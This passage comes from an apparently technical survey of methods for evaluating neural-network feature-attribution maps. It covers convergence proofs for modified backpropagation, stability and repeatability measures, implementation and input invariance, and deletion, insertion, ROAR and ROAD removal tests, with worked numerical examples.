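where $(\cdot)^+$ turns negative numbers into zero. For each layer $l$, the fractions form a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, and each column adds up to 1. The map is the product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v$, where the vector $v$ is zero except at the chosen class.

Suppose that each layer has two units and the same matrix,

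$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B gives these maps:

| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

After one layer, the maps for the two classes rank the features in opposite orders. After two, both rank the first feature higher, and after four the maps are nearly equal. Each layer multiplies the gap between them by 0.3, the difference between the two entries in the matrix's top row. If the layers had different matrices, each would multiply the gap by the difference between its own top-row entries, which can't be larger than 1 because all entries lie between 0 and 1. With negative entries, the factor can exceed 1. For example, a matrix with columns (1.2, −0.2) and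 (−0.3, 1.3) increases the gap by half at every layer.

Sixt and colleagues prove the general case for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approach a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The product of such a sequence converges to a rank-one matrix $c\gamma^T$, whose columns all point in the same direction $c$. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, so the choice of class affects only the number $\gamma^T v$, which scales the whole map and drops out when the map is normalized for display.

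The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with positive mixtures of the old ones, which lie inside the cone that the old columns span. The largest angle therefore never grows, and its cosine rises towards a limit of at most 1. Unless the matrices approach one of the excluded forms, this limit must be 1, because a lower limit would require the cosine to keep growing by a fixed factor, which is impossible.

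Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters in practice. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became indistinguishable at computer precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow convergence because each unit receives input from only a small area. If each filter covers a single pixel, the columns converge separately at each location, and the map can still differ between regions.

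To measure how much information from later layers is lost in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance scores at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both back towards the input, and computed the cosine similarity of the resulting maps. A value of 1 means that nothing from the later layers affects the map's direction. They used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. Nearly all the methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation, reached at least 0.99. For the positive-only LRP variant, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

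The class check separated the methods into the same two groups. When a random class was explained instead of the true one, SSIM between the two explanations stayed very close to 1 for the methods that converge and ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. The theorem does not cover all these failures. Guided backpropagation discards negative values in a way that is not a matrix product, and the argument for PatternAttribution rests partly on measurements from one network.

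Two of the backward-pass methods, the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, did not converge. The basic LRP rule equals input times gradient on ReLU networks. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and lets positive and negative scores influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT also converged, which is good evidence that negative scores prevent convergence.

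They also confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomized. In their own tests, guided backpropagation still fails when the later layers are randomized. The original finding that Guided Grad-CAM fails now looks unreliable.

A method can pass the class check and still have the same problem. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one, so its result depends on the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that the underlying convergence is unchanged. If two maps differ by 0.0004, subtracting them and rescaling the remainder can produce a vivid picture from a tiny part of the signal.

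Zheng and colleagues interpret such maps as showing which input information the network used, not as giving a score for each input. They point out that these methods have helped detect misleading cues in data. The methods may be useful for this, but that does not help someone who wants to know why the network chose the cat over the dog.

### Running the method again

For methods that rely on sampling, such as LIME and most versions of SHAP, repeatability is the average similarity between a map $R$ and $M$ further maps $R^{(m)}$ of the same prediction, computed with different seeds:

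$$\text{repeatability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}\bigl(R, R^{(m)}\bigr)$$

Whether repeated attribution maps count as similar can depend on the similarity measure. Schiller and colleagues computed which of 11 features made a wine-quality model uncertain. With SHAP, repeated maps had a cosine similarity of 0.96 but a Spearman correlation of 0.005, so the feature rankings were practically unrelated between runs. The scores were variances, which are never negative, and cosine similarity is high for any two positive maps that are nearly flat. The model's predictions were partly random in this experiment, but Integrated Gradients had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 under the same conditions.

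Fixing the seed makes any method perfectly repeatable without making it more accurate. It only hides how much the scores depend on the sample.

A single similarity score also doesn't show which part of a ranking is safe to use. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down the ranking stays reliable. They run the method many times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and rank the features by their average scores. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, they measure the distance

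$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)} ,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among the top $k$ features is at least some threshold apart.

If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the distance is 0.55 when their averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.98 when they are four apart. With a threshold of 0.9, only the second pair would count as reliably ordered. The tester has to choose the threshold. Conti and colleagues also assume that the features are independent near the input.

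One study tested LIME, SHAP, DiCE, which looks for input changes that would alter the prediction, and random scores as a control. It used 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets and ran every method 50 times per input. With a random forest as the predictor, SHAP's ranking stayed reliable at least as far down as LIME's for all inputs in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of the inputs in the other two. Features near the bottom of the rankings were usually harder to separate than those at the top.

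On the two datasets where SHAP always did at least as well, it had enough samples to return nearly the same scores on every run. A deterministic method would do equally well even if its scores were wrong. The measure describes how far to trust a single run, and a low $k$ can be remedied by averaging independent runs, since averaging 50 of them reduces the noise about sevenfold.

### Rewriting the network

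Implementation invariance requires that networks with equal outputs on every input also have equal attribution maps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restates this as a condition that the scores depend only on the mathematical function the network computes.

Gradients meet the requirement because, by the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of a function's steps gives the same result however the function is split into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. SHAP meets the requirement because it uses only the predictor's outputs, and SmoothGrad does because it averages gradients.

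The positive-only LRP rule can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. In this example, the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never negative, like brightness values. One network computes $f = x_1$ directly. The other has two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and outputs $h_1 - h_2$, which also equals $x_1$. At the input (1, 3), the gradient is (1, 0) for both networks. The positive-only LRP rule also gives (1, 0) for the first network. For the second, it drops the negative contribution of $h_2$, assigns the whole output of 1 to $h_1$, and splits it between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 1 to 3. The result is (0.25, 0.75), so three quarters of the credit goes to $x_2$, which has no effect on the output.

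A tester would miss this if they only reordered the hidden units, or only doubled a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Both changes leave the network's function unchanged, and the LRP rule gives the same map after either one.

Implementation invariance and the weight randomization test are compatible because they apply to different cases. Implementation invariance requires the map to stay the same when the weights differ but the outputs are the same for every input. The weight randomization test requires the map to change when a trained network's weights are randomized, which also changes its outputs and therefore the function to explain. For methods that use a network's internals, Nauta and colleagues specify that the tester should vary the implementation "without changing the actual function". The gradient satisfies both requirements because it depends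 only on the function.

### Retraining on correlated features

Two networks trained from different seeds almost never compute exactly the same function, so implementation invariance does not require them to have the same attribution map. Many users would still expect the ranking of features to stay the same after retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved that this expectation can conflict with two others when features are correlated (*The Attribution Impossibility*, 2026).

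Their three conditions concern a ranking of features by overall importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's importance score for $j$ is higher.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair, with no ties. This differs from both completeness in Co-12 and the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

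The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores $j$ higher and another that scores $k$ higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$, and a stable ranking keeps that order for all models. But a ranking that is faithful to the model that scores $k$ higher must put $k$ first.

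The team checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. How often its assumption holds is still open to dispute. It clearly holds if two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure handles them the same way, since swapping them in any model gives an equally good model with their scores exchanged. Correlation alone does not guarantee that it holds. If an outcome depends only on income, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.5 with income, a sensible training procedure will nearly always produce a model in which income ranks first. Caraker and colleagues also list other ways to avoid the result, including training that always produces the same model.

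They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their predictions about the size of the problem are less secure because they need further assumptions. For gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from a series of small decision trees, they assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it and that these counts follow certain formulas. If two features have a correlation of $r$, the favoured feature's score should then be $1/(1-r^2)$ times the other's, or 5.3 times at $r = 0.9$. In their experiments, the ratio at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

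One way to get a stable ranking is to average SHAP values over independently trained models, at least 25 in the recommended workflow, and report ties between features that the data do not distinguish. The average explains what the training procedure tends to learn, but it can be wrong about what a particular model used. A person whose loan application was refused by that model may need to know what it used.

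### Small changes to the input

Max-sensitivity, a common measure of continuity, is the largest change in the map over a set of slightly altered inputs, and average-sensitivity is the mean change. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes how testers usually estimate the maximum from a fixed number of random alterations. Adding more alterations can raise the estimate but never lower it, so two results are comparable only if they used the same number.

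Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, measure relative changes, so that methods whose scores have very different sizes can be compared. Their relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{R(x) - R(x')}{R(x)} \right\rVert_p}{\max\left( \left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min} \right)} ,$$

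where the divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measures the size of a vector, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The altered inputs $x'$ must be close to $x$ and have the same predicted class. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map.

For example, if one feature rises by 1% and one score changes from 0.10 to 0.12 while everything else stays the same, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. If the score had instead changed from 0.001 to 0.021, the same absolute change, the ratio would be 2,000. A single score near zero can therefore dominate the result.

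This probably explains why SHAP had the best RIS in Schiller and colleagues' wine experiment, about 5 compared with 24 to 26 for the gradient-based methods and LRP, even though its rankings were hardly repeatable. Its maps were almost flat, so they had few scores near zero to inflate the ratio. RIS also varied far more between inputs than the study's other measures.

The tester should require an alteration to keep the model's output nearly the same, as well as the predicted class. A small alteration could lower the model's confidence from 95% to 55% without changing the class, and a correct map might then have to change a lot. Schiller and colleagues apply such a limit for their uncertainty maps, keeping only alterations that change the model's uncertainty by less than 0.05.

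Agarwal and colleagues go further and argue that the map should change when the network reaches the same class through different internal computations. They propose two variants that divide the change in the map by the change in the network's internal activations or in its output scores. They compared the methods on three tabular datasets, altering each of 100 inputs 50 times. SmoothGrad was the most stable on these two variants, ahead of the other methods by 12.7% on average. One would expect this, because SmoothGrad already averages over noisy copies of the input.

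A correct map can change even when the output does not. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, changing the input from (1.00, 1.01) to (1.01, 1.00) leaves the output at 1.01, but the gradient jumps from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also moves all the credit to the other feature. The Shapley values barely change, from (0.50, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.50). All three methods are correct by their own definitions, so continuity is desirable but not required for a map to be correct.

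### Shifting every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input by a large amount but adjusted the network to compensate. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second version for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. In general, if the shift is $m$ and a first-layer unit has weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, the second version uses the bias

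$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m .$$

The unit then receives $w^T(x+m) + b_1 - w^T m = w^T x + b_1$, as before, so every later activation, the output and the gradient also stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attribution map should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The gradient and guided backpropagation passed, while input times gradient failed. A linear model shows why. For the model $f_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the input (0, 1), input times gradient gives the scores (0, 1). If we subtract 1 from both features, the input becomes (−1, 0) and the equivalent model is $f_2 = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3$. The output is still 1, but the scores are now (−2, 0).

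Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image, whose pixel values shifted with the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the digits by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. Both baselines failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They also used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, to show that someone who controls the preprocessing could manipulate an explanation without affecting any prediction.

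Integrated Gradients fails the test partly because of how the tester sets the baseline. In the shifted digits, zero stands for white instead of black, so a zero baseline now represents a different picture. Shifting the baseline by the same $m$ restores the original scores exactly, whether $m$ is a constant or a checkerboard, because $(x+m)-(x'+m) = x-x'$. Input times gradient has no baseline to adjust. The test is therefore useful mainly as a warning that a baseline has to mean something in the data and is not just a numerical value.

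Passing the input-shift test is little evidence for guided backpropagation, because the method's map depends only on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift doesn't change either.

### Entropy and compactness

Some evaluations measure compactness by how concentrated the scores are. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed low complexity as a criterion alongside faithfulness and low sensitivity. Their measure is the entropy of each feature's share of the total:

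$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} P_i \ln P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{|R_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |R_j|}$$

The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the credit and $\ln d$ if all $d$ features have equal shares. With four features, the shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give 0.94, compared with a maximum of 1.39. This entropy uses the size of the scores directly, unlike the one in Efficient MPRT.

Entropy values from images of different sizes are not directly comparable, because the maximum depends on $d$. Taking $e^H$ helps by giving the number of equally scored pixels that would have the same entropy. For ordinarily trained networks, Arrighi and colleagues report entropies of 6.81 for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 and 10.20 on larger photographs. These correspond to about 910 of 1,024 pixels (89%) and 27,000 of 50,176 (54%), so the maps of the larger photographs are more concentrated despite their higher entropy.

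Low entropy is not evidence that an attribution map is correct, because the formula does not involve the model. A program that assigned all the attribution to one random pixel would get a perfect score of 0. If a model used all its features equally, the correct map would get the worst possible score. Developers can also lower the entropy without learning anything about the model. For example, squaring the shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and rescaling them reduces the entropy from 1.28 to 1.08 without changing their ranking.

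## Removing features and watching the prediction

Removal checks compare an attribution map with the predictor's behaviour, whereas most of the checks so far compare one map with another. The tester removes features with high importance in the map and records what happens to the prediction.

### Single deletion

In single deletion, the tester replaces one feature with a neutral value such as zero and runs the predictor again. The tester then compares the change in the output with the feature's score. Nauta and colleagues class this as a test of correctness. The scores should be proportional to the changes, and a feature whose removal has no effect should score zero.

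The linear model $f(x) = 6x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$ outputs 10 for the input (1, 1, 1). Removing one feature at a time, by setting it to zero, lowers the output by 6, 3 and 1 respectively. An attribution map with the scores (6, 3, 1) matches these drops, so it passes. A map with the scores (100, 1.1, 1) fails, although it ranks the features in the same order.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Incremental deletion removes features one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the model's output after each step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko wanted a test that does not depend on human judgement, so in *RISE* (2018) they turned this procedure into a widely used metric, the area under the curve of the class probability against the share of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means the probability fell quickly.

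In the linear example, dividing the outputs by 10 and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2} + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0\right) = 0.33$ for the correct ranking.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ($x_1, x_2, x_3$) | 10, 4, 1, 0 | 0.33 |
| Random (average of all six orders) | 10, 6.7, 3.3, 0 | 0.50 |
| Reversed ($x_3, x_2, x_1$) | 10, 9, 6, 0 | 0.67 |

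Suppose the model answers "yes" when the output is above 5. The curve then gives information about three Co-12 properties:

- **Correctness:** The correct ranking has a smaller area than the random average. This is a low bar, because the order $x_2, x_1, x_3$ also beats it, with 0.43.
- **Output-completeness:** If the map highlights $x_1$ and $x_2$, removing both leaves 1 and the answer changes to "no", as it should. If it highlights only $x_2$, the output is still 7 and the answer stays the same.
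- **Compactness:** The answer changes after one removal in the correct order, but only after three in the reversed order.

The area barely distinguishes good maps from bad ones when importance is spread evenly. If all three weights were equal, every order would score 0.50, and a correct map would score no better than a random one. The curve also ignores the size of the scores, as *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out. The maps (6, 3, 1) and (100, 1.1, 1) have identical curves, so only single deletion can distinguish them.

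Insertion starts with an empty input and adds features in order of importance, so a high area under the output curve is good. In the example, the output rises through 0, 6, 9 and 10, and the area is 0.67. For a linear model with zero as the empty value, the insertion area always equals one minus the deletion area, so it adds no information. For other models, this equality may not hold.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) uses an older variant that runs deletion twice, once with the most relevant regions first and once with the least relevant first, and measures the area between the two curves. If the replacement values are the same, removing the least relevant features first produces the same inputs as insertion in reverse order, so the area between the curves equals the insertion area minus the deletion area.

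The deletion check and the preservation check each need only one altered input. The deletion check removes everything the map highlights, which should change the prediction. The prediction should stay the same in the preservation check, which keeps only what the map highlights. Both measure output-completeness, and a map that highlights the whole input passes both. Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the result with random removals of the same size, because any distortion of the input may shift the output a little.

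### Features that can replace each other

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case in which removal gives the wrong answer. The output is 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is active, and both are active. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so under a single-deletion check both should score zero, although together they account for the whole output. The Shapley values, which are ½ each, would fail this check.

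When two features can replace each other, incremental deletion makes the first one removed look useless and the other seem responsible for the whole prediction. Photographs contain many such features, such as a dog's two ears. Insertion is misleading when the model needs both features, because adding the first has no effect even though removing either one takes the output to zero. Using deletion and insertion together therefore covers both cases better than using either alone.

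### What to put in the gap

A predictor usually needs a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. Sarpong and Commey treat how to represent a missing feature as a modelling choice that researchers should report. This choice can change which ranking is correct. In the linear example, suppose removed features take their average values in the training data, (0.9, 0, 0). Removing each feature alone now lowers the output by 0.6, 3 and 1, so $x_1$ drops from first place to last.

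Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement for removed features favours particular attribution methods, even on linear models. Replacing features with zeros favours input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. Adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, because the size of the expected change then depends only on the weights. They also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one replacement to another.

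The insertion ranking was much more stable, but probably for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion starts from an artificial picture, so it rewards maps that quickly make the picture look normal to the network. By contrast, about 80% of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also favors deletion because it starts from the real picture. However, that paper's own method does best on deletion, and the paper notes that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

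For their insertion metric, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred picture, because a classifier may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. For their deletion metric, they replaced the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. A plain or noisy picture can still produce a confident prediction, though. Picard and colleagues found that this happened with most of their replacements, even when nothing of the original photograph was left.

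Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how misleading this can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the pictures rather than from lost information.

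### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues based their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), on retraining. The tester computes an attribution map for every training and test picture and replaces the top-scoring share of pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

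The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 carried information. The worst possible ranking removes the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy soon fell even under this ranking, which made the ranking appear to be good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

On three sets of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients harmed predictions less than removing random pixels. These methods also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

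ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all. A more basic problem is that ROAR tests the retrained networks instead of the original model. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information.

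The wolf and husky classifier shows why this second possibility matters. In its training pictures, both the snow and the animal reveal the label. A new network can therefore learn to use the animal if the tester follows a correct map and removes the snow, or the snow if the tester follows a wrong map and removes the animal. Accuracy could stay high in both cases, so the tester could not use ROAR to tell which map was right. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection in general terms.

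*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a worse map can get a better ROAR score. In a simplified version of the proof, the label always equals the first of two features, but some models rely on the first and others on the second. A correct map marks the feature that its model uses. A program that always marks the first feature gets a better ROAR score without examining the model, because removing that feature always destroys the information about the label. ROAR thus rewards finding what predicts the label, which may differ from what the model uses.

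### When the hole gives away the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the pattern of missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can infer the side from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

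They describe the effect with mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the picture after removal, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is what the mask reveals about the class beyond what the altered picture shows. If a constant colour marks the hole, the altered picture shows the whole mask, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

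On CIFAR-10, a network given only masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. This may partly explain why the gradient did worse than random removal in ROAR, because random masks contain no information about the class.

Li and colleagues showed the effect directly by removing 70% of each picture in two ways. After they removed a central disc, a retrained network reached 60% accuracy. When they also removed a small region at the edge, whose position depended on the class, accuracy was 88%, although both procedures destroyed most of the object.

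Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the hole hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}),$$

and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves the equations for all of them together.

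They tested eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and three noise-based variants of each. The table gives the rank correlation between different procedures' rankings of the methods.

| Procedures compared | Constant colour | ROAD's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
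| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference, ROAD omits it and tests the original model. This took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. But values interpolated from the surroundings can leave some of the information in place, much as blurring does.

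### A bias towards smooth maps

ROAR and ROAD results also depend on whether the removed pixels are grouped together. Song and colleagues removed random pixels from photographs of birds, either scattered or in one rectangle, and retrained the network. Neither choice of pixels depends on the model, but removing a rectangle lowers accuracy far more. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
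|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

They then blurred existing attribution maps, which cannot add any information about the model. Blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurred maps may still be more useful, since networks respond to groups of pixels and averaging removes noise, but that defence does not apply to the random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad both tend to remove whole objects, so these methods may owe part of their success to this bias. Song and colleagues suggest reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside their scores.

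### Realistic replacements and models used to gaps

Another remedy is to have a generative model fill the removed region with realistic content. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) did this with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce convincing pictures. This takes more work than interpolation because someone has to train the generator. The generator can also restore the evidence the tester removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of the classifier that relies on snow. When the tester removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with new snow, so the prediction stays the same. The generator may also add snow where the tester removed the animal, which strengthens the evidence the classifier uses.

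Their own replacement is a picture optimized so that the activations feeding the network's last layer are close to zero. It depends on the network but not on the photograph, so it cannot restore the snow. In their tests, it removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. But each network needs its own picture, and the optimization may not find the best one.

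A tester can also get the model used to gaps. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model once on inputs with random parts missing. Random gaps reveal nothing about the class, and the same copy serves for every attribution method. To test a map, they remove a random part of the highlighted features and never more than the share $\beta$ of the input that was missing in fine-tuning. With $s$ highlighted features out of $d$ and a chosen fraction $\alpha$, the number removed is at most

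$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d).$$

For a picture with 1,000 pixels, 300 of them highlighted, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 100 pixels rather than 150. The F-Fidelity paper validated the test by adding increasing amounts of noise to an attribution method, so the correct ranking of the versions was known. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics did. But it tests a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may rely on different features than the original.

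That objection no longer applies if the fine-tuned model is the one people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with RoBERTa, a language model. Fine-tuning it with masked words made masked inputs normal for the model and did not reduce its performance on any of 16 datasets. This is probably the cleanest solution for anyone who can still choose how to train the model, but it does not help with a model already in use.

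### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use deletion and insertion, but more carefully. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve and averages the result over 1,000 images. It repeats the evaluation with two kinds of replacement because the choice affects the results. It also reports the smallest removal that changes the predicted class.

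For language models, the tester removes tokens (words or parts of words). *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of them at a time and counts how often the predicted class changes. Because it counts changes, a high deletion area and a low insertion area are good, the reverse of the usual. According to the paper, Value Zeroing, which scores features by zeroing them, should have an advantage when the metric measures changes in probability. Any method that works by removing features has a similar advantage in a removal test, especially if it uses the same replacement as the test.

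*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) studies models that reason in text about images, where there may be no single class to track. It measures the likelihood of the model's original reasoning, averaged per token, and rescales each curve between its values for the intact and the fully altered input. It then replaces each point with the lowest value so far for deletion, or the highest so far for insertion. This keeps the curves from reversing direction, but it can only improve a method's score, and it hides cases in which removing a supposedly important token made the original reasoning more likely.

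Developers can also optimize a map directly for these metrics, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimized for the insertion curve and then examined the network's internal computation. It warns that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction in one series of altered pictures. The network may process those pictures quite differently from the original.

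No replacement solves all these problems. A removal score is therefore most credible when a method still outperforms the others under several replacements and in both orders of removal, and clearly beats random masks as smooth as its own. For a predictor already in use, ROAD is a sensible first choice because it takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. ROAR is better suited to finding which pixels carry information about the label.

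## Testing on models whose reasoning is known

In a removal test, testers alter a predictor's inputs and infer what it relies on from how its output changes. If they already know what it relies on, they can compare the attribution map directly with the right answer. They can get this knowledge in three ways.

In a white-box check, the predictor is simple enough to read. *Unifying VXAI* lists linear regression, additive models and decision trees as typical choices. The tester runs the attribution method as if the model were a black box, then compares the scores with the model's formula or tree. The reasoning of such models is fully known, but methods like Grad-CAM cannot run on them.

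In a controlled synthetic data check, the tester plants a feature in the training data, trains an ordinary network and expects the map to highlight that feature. Because the tester knows what is in the data but not how the network reasons, Nauta and colleagues accept this check only where it is reasonable to assume that the network learned the intended reasoning.

The surest way to know a neural network's reasoning is to set its weights by hand, so that the tester knows both the data and the computation.

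### What high accuracy leaves open

If only the planted feature separates the classes, a network must use that feature to classify accurately, but it may use only part of it. For example, a network can distinguish squares from circles using only the corners.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the bottom right. The network classified both correctly. It was still 100% accurate when it saw only the objects near the edge, but its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when it saw only the central objects. A map that highlighted only the edge objects would therefore have been correct, yet it would have scored badly against the planted features. Two training pictures is an extreme case, and more varied data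 would make such partial learning less likely, but accuracy alone can't rule it out.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where each animal always had its own kind of background. A network trained on this data could recognize the classes from either the background or the animal alone, but the dataset's creators had treated the background as the correct attribution.

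Newer benchmarks still depend on the same assumption. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles in crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The scenes are unrelated to the class, so crediting them is very probably a mistake. It is less certain that the whole shape deserves credit.

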